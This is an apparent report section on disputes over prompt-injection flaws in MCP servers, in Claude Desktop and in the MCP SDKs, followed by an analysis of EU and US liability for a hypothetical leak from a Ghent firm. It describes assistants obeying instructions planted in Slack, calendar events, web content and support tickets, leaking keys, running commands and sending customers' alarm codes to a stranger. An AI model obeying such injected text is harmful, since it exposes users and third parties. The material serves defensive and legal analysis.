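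### A Slack server that Anthropic had retired

Anthropic released ready-made servers with MCP, including one for Slack. In May 2025, Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, told Anthropic that this server could leak data through link previews. The blog's *Security Advisory* explains that Slack's systems visit a posted link to fetch a preview of the page. If an injected instruction makes an assistant post a link to the attacker's site with private data in the address, the preview request delivers that data to the site without anyone clicking the link.

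The attack works even if the server can post only to one private Slack channel. A user with this setup might reasonably let the assistant post without approval, expecting only colleagues to see the messages. Rehberger gives no success rate, but he demonstrated the attack with Claude Code, which leaked a key from a developer's settings file, and with Claude Desktop, which leaked a message from another channel.

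Slack lets software turn off previews for each message, and Rehberger's proposed fix was two lines long. He reported the flaw on 27 May, and Anthropic archived the server on 29 May without patching it. He couldn't tell whether his report had prompted the archiving, since Anthropic retired many of its reference servers around that time. Anthropic told him it was happy for him to publish. As far as he could tell, it didn't plan to issue a CVE, the public catalogue entry that many companies use to learn that their software is vulnerable.

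Archiving the code did not help people who were already using it. The package still had more than 14,000 downloads a week. Embrace The Red infers from this that there could be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations, though some of the downloads are probably automated.

Anthropic can't be expected to maintain free examples forever, but it had presented this server as ready-made. It retired the server two days after learning of a two-line fix, which it could easily have applied first. The person who found the flaw was left to warn users.

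### A calendar connected to a command tool

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a calendar attack much like the one the MCP maintainers discuss, in which no single component has a bug. The researchers, whose company sells browser security, used Claude Desktop with Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands. They asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", and Claude followed plain instructions in one event to download and run code.

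LayerX rated this flaw 10, the maximum severity, and said it affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users. LayerX argued that calendar text should not reach a tool that can run code unless the user has given explicit, informed consent at least once.

The researchers say Anthropic "decided not to fix" the flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions "at this time". Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes Anthropic's reason, that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". Anthropic described Claude Desktop's MCP support as a local development tool whose users choose the servers and grant the permissions. A spokesperson added that the attack requires the user to have deliberately installed these tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts".

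That last point makes the severity score much less convincing. LayerX says that the attack needed "no confirmation prompt", but doesn't say whether the researchers had turned the prompts off. Claude Desktop asked before every call by default in 2025. Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* adds that a default installation can't execute code, so the user must have set up both the calendar and the command tool. Probably well under 10,000 people were actually exposed.

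Anthropic's description of the product as a local development tool is less convincing. People who want help with their calendar are not obviously using such a tool, and Anthropic itself had published one-click extensions for iMessage and Apple Notes.

The two companies also mean different things by permission. A user who lets Claude use the calendar, and later the command tool, without asking has approved each one, but may never have realised that anyone who can send them a calendar invitation can now suggest commands for Claude to run on their computer. In CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson says that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and by the security controls already on the user's system. This makes the user responsible for the combination of tools,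 even though no prompt described it.

Outside experts disagree about this. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, told CSO Online that agents are meant to chain actions together, and that companies should address the risk by controlling which extensions their staff install. But he also thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries. Rock Lambros of the security firm RockCyber pointed out that Anthropic had already built sandboxing for Claude Code, which weakens the argument that agents simply work this way.

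Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher, said that Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet all ask permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. If so, Anthropic could do the same, but Paz gave no details of the comparison, and browser-based agents have much less access to the computer than Claude Desktop. Paz expected a fix to take weeks and a full redesign. A narrower change seems possible. Once Claude Desktop has read text that an outsider could have written, it would always ask before running a command, whatever the user allowed earlier.

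### Commands in a configuration file

The fourth dispute is about running commands rather than leaking data, but an attacker who can run commands on a machine can usually read its files. This report includes it because the two sides argued publicly about who should fix the flaw.

To connect a client to a local server, the SDK starts whatever program the configuration names, with the options listed there. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, from April 2026, reports that the SDKs don't check whether the program is an MCP server. If it isn't, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run.

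This is harmless when the user or the application's developer wrote the configuration, but the researchers found products that let outsiders write it. Some were web services that accepted a configuration from anyone who could reach them. In the code editor Windsurf, hostile content could make the AI assistant add an entry to the configuration file, and the entry then ran with no further action from the user. OX Security ran commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 disclosures to individual projects. It counted over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimated that up to 200,000 instances were vulnerable.

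#### What Anthropic said and what OX Security reported

OX Security says it repeatedly recommended changes at the source and that Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". Two longer statements from Anthropic to the researchers are on record. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that harshly criticises Anthropic and promotes its author's own security tool, reproduces one of them. In that statement, Anthropic says that starting a program is "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that the design is "a secure default".

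ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes Anthropic as saying the finding isn't a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That reasoning applies to the attacks on code editors, where an assistant edits a configuration file, but not to the attacks on web services, where a stranger supplies the configuration and no user approves anything.

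"Fault-Diversion" is the researchers' name for Anthropic's approach, and the statement that developers are responsible for checking their inputs is the researchers' summary of Anthropic's position, not a quotation. The nearest direct quotation, about "the responsibility of the application author", comes from LangChain, which makes a framework for building AI applications. The summary is probably fair, though, because ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio and to stress that developers are responsible for securing their own code.

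#### One repair at the source

OX Security argues that a change to the SDKs would reach every project built on them, whereas otherwise each developer would have to discover the problem alone. Its researchers told ITPro that "developers are not security engineers". Of the ten affected products they list, three had a patch when they published, and six were marked "reported".

OX Security's best example is Flowise, a tool for building AI agents. Its developers knew about the danger and allowed only certain commands. OX Security got past this filter in one step because one of the permitted programs can run other commands.

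The researchers proposed several fixes. The SDKs could start only servers that a developer had declared in advance, run only commands on a permitted list, or require developers to set a flag marked as dangerous before passing in a command received while the application is running.

#### Starting a program is the purpose

Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, accepts the individual bugs but rejects the idea that MCP is flawed at its core. A local server is a program, and a stdio connection exists to start it. Hirschberg, the chief technology officer of a security company, points out that many programming tools run commands they find in a file. For example, npm does so when it installs a package, and Jupyter, which data scientists use to write and run code, has started programs from a very similar file since about 2015.

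Hirschberg focuses on the check a tool makes before it runs a command from an untrusted file. He rates this check as medium for Claude Desktop and Cursor, which require approval for each server and a restart. Some widely used tools have no such check.

After auditing his own MCP server, Smimite similarly concludes in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that the vulnerable products are applications that let outsiders choose the command. The SDK relies on those applications to check the command beforehand.

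They are right that the bug is in the application. The SDK receives a command as text and has no way to determine whether a developer typed it or a stranger sent it. Only the application has that information. The Flowise example also counts against one of the researchers' proposals, a list of permitted commands inside the SDK, because that list would fail in the same way if it included the same program.

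The flag is a better idea. Someone connecting a public web form to the SDK would have to type a warning into their own code, and some of them would notice what they were doing. It wouldn't stop an attack, and plenty of developers would copy it from an example without thinking. The main drawback is that existing applications would stop working until their developers added it. That seems acceptable for a library that so many projects depend on, and Anthropic hasn't explained in its published statements why it wouldn't be.

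Hirschberg also concedes that AI has changed the situation, because older tools were designed on the assumption that a person reads a configuration file before it runs, and an AI assistant can now write one by following instructions on a web page. He would tie each approval to the exact contents of the file, so that any edit requires a new approval. The security company Cantina describes a flaw of this kind in Cursor, which let attackers use prompt injection to add a server to a user's configuration. Cursor's published remedy was to stop the assistant from changing those files without approval. Cursor therefore accepted the flaw as its own when the user had no say, but it told the OX researchers that the behaviour is by design when the user has to click "accept".

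#### Repairs one product at a time

The researchers first contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, a month after the MCP project had moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, so changes to the SDKs were by then formally up to the project's maintainers. The maintainers are open about the risk, and Cantina quotes notes from one of their meetings in March that describe stdio as "arbitrary local binary execution". Under the project's current policy, this is still intended behavior.

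That leaves each product's owner to make the repairs. On 11 January, OX Security reported a serious flaw to the maintainers of Langflow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications. An outsider could obtain a session token without logging in and then use the MCP settings to run commands. OX Security received a direct acknowledgement on 18 March.

*MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that IBM published a bulletin on 28 October that included two critical Langflow flaws. One was an incomplete fix to an automatic login, which still gave full administrator access to anyone who requested it. IBM took responsibility for its own product, as Hirschberg and Smimite would expect. But a flaw much like the one in the January report was still present nine months later, the outcome the OX researchers had warned about.

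Individual developers may have to do more of this work in future. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 revision moves security enforcement from the protocol to the developers who build on it.

### What predicted a fix

| Report | Component | Reporter's claim | Anthropic's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | Three extensions that Anthropic wrote and promoted | A web page could make them run commands | Confirmed, severity 8.9 | Fixed in eight weeks |
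| Embrace The Red | Anthropic's reference server for Slack | Link previews could leak data | Had no objection to publication | Archived without a fix |
| LayerX | Claude Desktop, combining a calendar with a command tool | A calendar event could lead to commands without consent | "Falls outside our current threat model" | No fix as of February 2026 |
| OX Security | The official SDKs | They run any command in a configuration | "Expected" | Policy now advises caution; some products patched |

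Severity scores were a poor guide to which flaws got fixed. The flaw scored 8.9 was fixed, but the one scored 10 was not. However, Anthropic had confirmed the 8.9 score, while the 10 came from the people who reported the flaw.

Whether Anthropic fixed a reported flaw depended less on who wrote the component than on whether Anthropic still backed it. Anthropic had created the extensions, the Slack server and the original SDKs, but it fixed only the extensions, which it was still promoting at the top of its own marketplace.

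Anthropic could have done something about all four problems, so its ability to fix them doesn't explain the pattern either. The cases differ in whether anyone else could act. Users of the Chrome extension had no practical remedy except to uninstall it. In the other three cases, someone else could be held responsible, because users could patch their own copy of the Slack server or turn Claude's approval prompts back on, and application developers could check their own configurations.

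The type of flaw was the clearest predictor of whether a vendor treated it as its own. The extensions contained an ordinary programming error, and nobody could claim they were meant to run a stranger's commands. Claude Desktop and the SDKs worked as designed, and the harm came from what people had connected to them. The Slack server falls in between, since it posted messages correctly but left on a Slack feature that is dangerous for an AI assistant. With only four cases, and one fix among them, these explanations can't be fully separated.

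Sorting reports this way helps a team decide which bugs to patch, but it's a bad way to decide who is responsible for a leak, because the client controls how tools are combined and everyone else sees only parts of the combination. A report that doesn't qualify as a vulnerability can still justify a design change. The MCP project handles such reports through a security group that vets new threats and passes them to whichever group owns that part of the protocol, including the one working on tool labels (Model Context Protocol). Anthropic owns the way Claude Desktop combines a calendar with a command tool.

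## What law and official guidance assign to each party

Courts and regulators decide who compensates the people whose data leaked. The laws they would apply don't mention MCP. Their text settles some points, but others depend on how a court would extend rules legislators wrote for other products.

In a hypothetical case, a heating-repair firm in Ghent with eight employees uses an AI application on a business plan. The owner adds a custom server run by the company that hosts the firm's support tickets and customer records, and lets the assistant answer tickets without approval. A stranger submits a ticket containing instructions to look up recent customers and paste their details into the reply. When an employee asks the assistant to clear the morning's tickets, the ticketing server works as its developer intended, but the assistant follows the ticket's instructions and sends the stranger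 the names, addresses and alarm codes of 200 households.

### Roles under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is binding law and has applied since 2018. It distinguishes controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, who handle it on the controller's behalf. The Ghent firm is the controller of its customers' records. On a business plan, the vendor is normally the firm's processor, under a data processing agreement.

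The server operator's role depends on what it does with the data and who engaged it:

| Who runs the server | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ticketing company under contract to the firm | The firm's own processor | It stores and returns tickets for the firm |
| An airline that takes a booking | Separate controller | It uses the passenger's details to run its own business |
| A search company that the vendor hired for its own product | The vendor's sub-processor | The vendor engaged it to help serve customers |
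| The firm itself, on its own computer | No separate role | The software's developer receives no data |

Customers would benefit most if the operator were the vendor's sub-processor, because under Article 28 the vendor would need their authorisation to hire the operator and would remain fully liable to them for its work. The operator of a custom server doesn't fit this role well, because the customer chose the server and the vendor never hired anyone. Under OpenAI's developer terms, neither side handles personal data for the other, which also suggests that the operator isn't a sub-processor. Such labels aren't conclusive, since regulators and courts look at what each company actually does, but here the contract is consistent with the facts.

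The vendors' argument that the customer chose the server therefore has legal support. Article 28 also requires the firm to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security, and to have a contract with each. The firm probably has a contract with its ticketing company, but almost certainly not with the stranger who runs a weather server. If an employee's query to that server includes a customer's name and address, the firm needs a legal basis for disclosing them, which few owners of small firms would think of when adding the server.

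The GDPR does not apply to someone who connects a server at home for purely personal purposes, but it does apply to the companies that supply the client and the server.

### The vendor's duty of security

Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost, and the nature of the data and its use. A vendor's terms can allocate losses between the vendor and the firm, but they can't remove this duty.

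In Ghent, the vendor's duty covers what its own systems did with the data. Those systems put a stranger's ticket and the customer records into the same context, generated a reply containing alarm codes, and sent it. The ticketing company's duty covers what happens on its servers. OpenAI's data residency guarantee ends at much the same boundary between the vendor's systems and the third party's servers.

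In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a theft by outsiders doesn't in itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. Because the agency was a controller, the ruling leaves some doubt about who has to prove what when the defendant is a processor.

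A regulator might ask the vendor why an eight-person firm couldn't restrict what the assistant put in a reply. If the vendor sells that kind of control to larger customers, as OpenAI does with its parameter constraints, it can't easily argue that the control is beyond the state of the art. It could still argue that a pattern that matches email addresses wouldn't have caught alarm codes in free text. The regulator would also ask the firm why an assistant that read strangers' messages could see alarm codes and reply unsupervised.

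#### Whose instruction was it?

A processor may handle personal data only on the controller's instructions, and it can be liable for damage if it acts outside them. Under OpenAI's terms, enabling an app counts as an instruction to send data to that app. The firm whose records leaked would answer that it had asked for help with tickets, and that a stranger gave the instruction to send out the records.

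In ordinary language, the firm is right. But if every injected call fell outside the customer's instructions, a vendor would be liable for every successful injection, however good its safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with a duty that requires only appropriate measures. A court might therefore avoid deciding whether the call fell outside the instructions and ask whether the vendor's security was adequate.

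### How far the *Fashion ID* ruling reaches

Critics of the disclaimers can point to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2019 ruling in *Fashion ID*. Fashion ID, an online clothing retailer, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button made each visitor's browser send personal data to Facebook, whether or not the visitor clicked it or had a Facebook account. When a German consumer association sued, Fashion ID replied that it had no influence over what the browser sent or what Facebook did with it. Vendors say something similar about custom servers.

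The Court held that Fashion ID was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for anything Facebook did with it afterwards. The retailer had a "decisive influence" over the transfer, which would not have happened without the button, and it gained publicity in return. Fashion ID was a joint controller even though it never had access to the data. The Court added that joint responsibility need not be equal.

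The judges applied the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which the GDPR has since replaced. The GDPR defines a controller in almost the same way, so the reasoning probably still applies. Mondaq's *CJEU Fashion ID Case On The Use Of Like Buttons* describes the ruling as a wide interpretation of who counts as a controller, in line with the Court's earlier decisions. Potential liability is greater under the GDPR. *Fashion ID*, a commentary by the international law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that each joint controller can be liable for the entire damage unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

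Splitting responsibility at the moment of transmission fits the critics' case well, but it is hard to decide which party corresponds to the retailer, Fashion ID. In Ghent, the firm looks most like Fashion ID because it connected another company's service to a tool that handles its customers' data, and did so for its own benefit. The vendor looks more like the maker of the browser that sent the data, and the case did not concern browser makers.

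A vendor does more than a browser maker because its model generates the content of each call, which gives the vendor more influence over the transfer than Fashion ID had. But a vendor whose model generates that content for a customer's task and purposes is still acting as a processor, because a controller must also help decide the purpose.

The analogy is stronger for consumer accounts, where the vendor is generally already a controller. Suppose a freelancer accepts a listed connector that Claude suggests, and Claude then sends it more of the conversation than the task needs. Anthropic chose to offer that connector and benefits commercially from a more useful product. This arrangement resembles the "Like" button quite closely, though a court would still have to find that Anthropic and the connector's operator shared the purpose of the transfer.

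*Fashion ID* also concerned a transfer that both companies had accepted as part of a commercial bargain, whereas neither the vendor nor the ticketing company wanted to send alarm codes to a stranger. The ruling is therefore more useful for claims about routine oversharing than for claims about prompt injection, for which Article 32 is the better basis.

### Product liability without compensation for leaks

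The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers only listed types of damage, which limits its value to injured people, although its other provisions look much more promising. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected that date from 9 December. Older products remain under the previous rules, but an update that substantially modifies a product can bring it under the new ones.

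The Directive covers software, including cloud services, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When the technology makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely.

#### Is a custom server within the manufacturer's control?

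A manufacturer is liable for a defective component that is integrated into or connected to its product within the "manufacturer's control". This includes third-party components if the manufacturer authorises or consents to the connection.

According to the Directive's recitals, the explanatory introduction that courts use to interpret it, a manufacturer doesn't consent "merely by providing for the technical possibility" of a connection, by recommending certain brands, or by failing to prohibit a component. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore don't consent to a server just by letting customers add any server they choose. This is probably the clearest support for the vendors' position in EU law.

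Listed servers are harder to classify. A manufacturer has control over a third party's component if it presents the component as part of its own product. The recitals give the example of a smart television advertised with a video application that the buyer has to download from another company's website. The television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the application. A connector in Claude's directory falls somewhere between that application and a recommended brand, and whether Anthropic has control over it may depend on how Anthropic advertises it.

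#### Is the client itself defective?

The ticketing server in Ghent had no defect, so the recital about connections doesn't settle the case. But the vendor's client may have been defective, and the vendor controls the client for as long as the vendor can update it. A court assessing the client would consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people connect to it.

Several of the vendors' usual defences would then fail:

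- A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.
- The stranger's attack doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals specifically mention outsiders who exploit a cybersecurity vulnerability.
- Contract terms can't limit or exclude liability to the injured person, so a cap like the one in Anthropic's consumer terms would have no effect.

The injured person's own negligence can still reduce the award. It remains unsettled whether susceptibility to prompt injection is a defect, which depends on how much safety the public is entitled to expect. A vendor would argue that people cannot expect a product to be immune when no product is. A claimant could reply that people can at least expect an assistant not to send alarm codes to a stranger without asking. The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect looks weak, because vendors publish descriptions of the problem.

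#### Which losses count

None of this helps the 200 households much, because the Directive compensates for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Its recitals distinguish destroyed data from leaked data and state that a privacy infringement or a purely financial loss doesn't by itself create liability. The firm can't claim compensation because only natural persons can.

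The Directive might cover a few unusual cases. If a prompt injection made an assistant delete someone's family photos, the owner could claim the cost of restoring them. Someone who developed a medically recognised psychological illness after a leak might have a claim. A household might also have one if burglars learned its alarm code from a leak and damaged its front door, provided the court accepted such a long chain of causes. For an ordinary leak, claimants have to rely on the GDPR, whose compensation rules the Directive leaves intact.

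The Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably includes many hobbyists' MCP servers. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for its defects.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* regulates how manufacturers build and maintain products but doesn't give leak victims a right to compensation. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software together with its "remote data processing solutions" (European Union, 2024). A downloaded client such as Claude Desktop fits this definition, along with the parts of Anthropic's cloud that it needs to work. A service that people use only through a web browser may not.

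As adopted, the Act applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those in products already on the market. They have 24 hours from learning of an exploited vulnerability to send an early warning to the authorities, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

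Those later duties include exercising due diligence so that third-party components don't compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever maintains it and deal with the vulnerability in its own product. These rules clearly cover official MCP software inside a commercial client, so from December 2027 a vendor won't be able to leave a flaw there entirely to the project's maintainers. They probably don't cover a custom server, because the customer connects it after the product is on the market.

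The Act also requires a secure default configuration and a design that limits how attackers can get in. These requirements apply to the client regardless of who wrote the server. They could eventually matter more for MCP than the rule on components, because a regulator could ask whether a client is secure if its default is to send private data without approval.

It is less clear whether the vendor would have to report the Ghent leak. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A vendor might conclude that it has no vulnerability to report if it considers the attack outside its threat model, as Anthropic said of the calendar attack on Claude Desktop, but the vendor's own classification doesn't bind the authorities.

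### Contract, negligence and the FTC in the United States

If the heating firm were in Ohio, its contract with the vendor would matter more. American courts usually enforce liability limits in contracts between businesses, though many make exceptions for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. The 200 households signed nothing with the vendor, so the contract doesn't bind them.

The households could sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the vendor owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused them harm. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a mere risk of future harm isn't enough to sue for damages in federal court, so a household that changed its alarm code before anything happened might struggle to sue there.

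American judges sometimes decide what counts as reasonable care using a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Under the formula, a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose burden (B) was less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Under the formula, the same leak could be the vendor's negligence and not the firm's. Suppose a leak costs $50,000 and each small firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of one in a given year. The expected loss is $50 a year per firm, so a firm that declined to pay $2,000 for a security gateway would not be negligent. Across a vendor's 10,000 such customers, the expected loss is $500,000 a year, so the vendor should pay $200,000 for a safer default that prevents most of the leaks. These figures are invented, and a court might find that the vendor owed the households no duty.

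The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A vendor could be deceiving its customers if it displayed a "verified" label without carrying out the review it described, or promised that its software would ask for confirmation when it didn't. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court accepted that careless data security can meet this test.

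Approval prompts matter legally because they affect whether someone could "reasonably avoid" the harm. The vendor would say that the firm could have kept approvals on, but the households had no such choice. However, the FTC generally can't impose a fine for a first violation of this rule.

There is little precedent specific to MCP, so any prediction about how an American court would divide responsibility is an inference from older kinds of cases. The NSA's May 2026 paper on the protocol lists real-world security problems, including the GitHub and WhatsApp attacks, but cites no lawsuit or enforcement action over a leak through a connected tool. There may have been some, since companies often settle such disputes privately.

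A discussion draft from some members of Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The leak in the example seems to fit, since the model acted against the wishes of everyone except the attacker, and the households are third parties. It is less clear who would be liable when one company makes the model and another makes the client.

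In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a separate draft Senate bill that would create new liabilities for both developers and deployers and override state AI rules. A firm like the one in the example could count as a deployer, but neither proposal is law.

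### What the security agencies recommend

Official guidance doesn't create legal duties, but a court or regulator could use it as evidence of what careful companies do. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced it on 30 April.

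The agencies address most of their design advice to developers, and their advice on deployment and monitoring to vendors and operators, so they don't leave security to the customer. They say that system designers or operators, not the AI system, should decide when an action needs human approval. The ChatGPT setting that asks only before "important" actions seems to conflict with this advice, because ChatGPT judges which actions are important. OpenAI could reply that its designers wrote the criteria and an administrator chose the setting.

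The agencies also recommend checking that third-party components come from trusted sources and limiting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. This advice is mainly for developers and vendors, and under a strict reading, a vendor that accepts any server address isn't following it. But the agencies may have meant whoever assembles the agent, and in Ghent the firm did part of that work.

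One of their scenarios is also about support tickets. An organisation connects an outside scheduling component to its ticketing agent without reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker compromises the component, and because the agent still relies on old permissions, the attacker gains access to customer accounts and billing. The organisation is largely to blame for the careless set-up. Responsibility is harder to assign in the Ghent case, because nobody compromised any component and a review of the ticketing server's code would have found nothing wrong.

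The broadest recommendation is that organisations use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice and recommended human review, particularly when an agent deals with third-party services. By that standard, the firm should not have given the assistant access to alarm codes. A court that relied on this advice would probably also ask what the vendor had told small businesses its product was for.

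#### The NSA on approval

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which the NSA released on 20 May 2026, deals with the protocol directly. Under "Poor approval workflows", the agency criticises implementations that can't keep a lasting record of a user's approvals. It also objects that a server can often change its capabilities or data access after the user has approved it, without asking for consent again.

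The NSA mostly criticises the protocol and the people who build with it, but it addresses its recommendations mainly to organisations that adopt MCP. It advises them to choose maintained servers, run them locally for private data, filter outgoing traffic, log every call and scan their networks for unauthorised servers. Some of the advice is for developers of clients and servers, who are told, for example, to validate the inputs to each tool. The agency argues that organisations can apply most of the advice with standard software practices.

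Following the NSA's advice is realistic for its main audience of defence contractors and government systems, but much less realistic for an eight-person boiler repair company. The agency also warns that MCP-aware security proxies are still immature, so even a larger company can't simply buy the missing protection. The advice shows what a capable customer can do about weak defaults, but that doesn't mean the customer should be responsible for them.

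The NSA's account of the GitHub attack is also misleading about who was to blame. The agency attributes the leak to overly broad permissions that let "malicious or compromised tools" read private repositories. The permissions were broad, but the attack came through an issue posted by a stranger, and nobody had compromised GitHub's server. Readers of the NSA's account might conclude that vetting the server would have prevented the leak.

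### Who pays for the leak in Ghent

The firm has to act first, by reporting the breach to the data protection authority. It almost certainly has to tell the households too, because a stranger now has their addresses and alarm codes. Processors must notify the firm once they are aware of a breach, but the vendor and the ticketing company may not know about this one, since they may have seen only a normal reply to a ticket.

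Under Article 82 of the GDPR, the households can claim for financial losses and for non-material harm such as distress. The firm would be easier to claim against than the vendor. It chose the server, exposed the alarm codes and turned off approval, so it would find it very hard to prove that it was not in any way responsible. To succeed against the vendor, the households would have to show that it broke a processor's duties, most likely the duty of security, or acted outside the firm's instructions. The ticketing company is the least likely to pay, although a court could ask whether it should have marked which text came from outsiders.

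Small changes in the facts would change the result. If the owner had left approval on and the prompt had clearly shown the alarm codes and the recipient, an employee's click on "Approve" would have made the firm's position much worse. If the codes had been hidden past the edge of a box in the prompt, the same click would be evidence against the vendor. The vendor's position would be weaker still if it had promised to confirm every reply and had not done so.

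If both the firm and the vendor are responsible, each household can recover its whole loss from either of them, and whoever pays can claim a share back from the other. The vendor's liability cap gives it no defence against the households. The vendor would probably cite the cap if the firm claimed a share back, though lawyers could argue about whether a contract can limit that right. An eight-person firm may not have the money to compensate 200 households, so the households have a good reason to sue the vendor as well.
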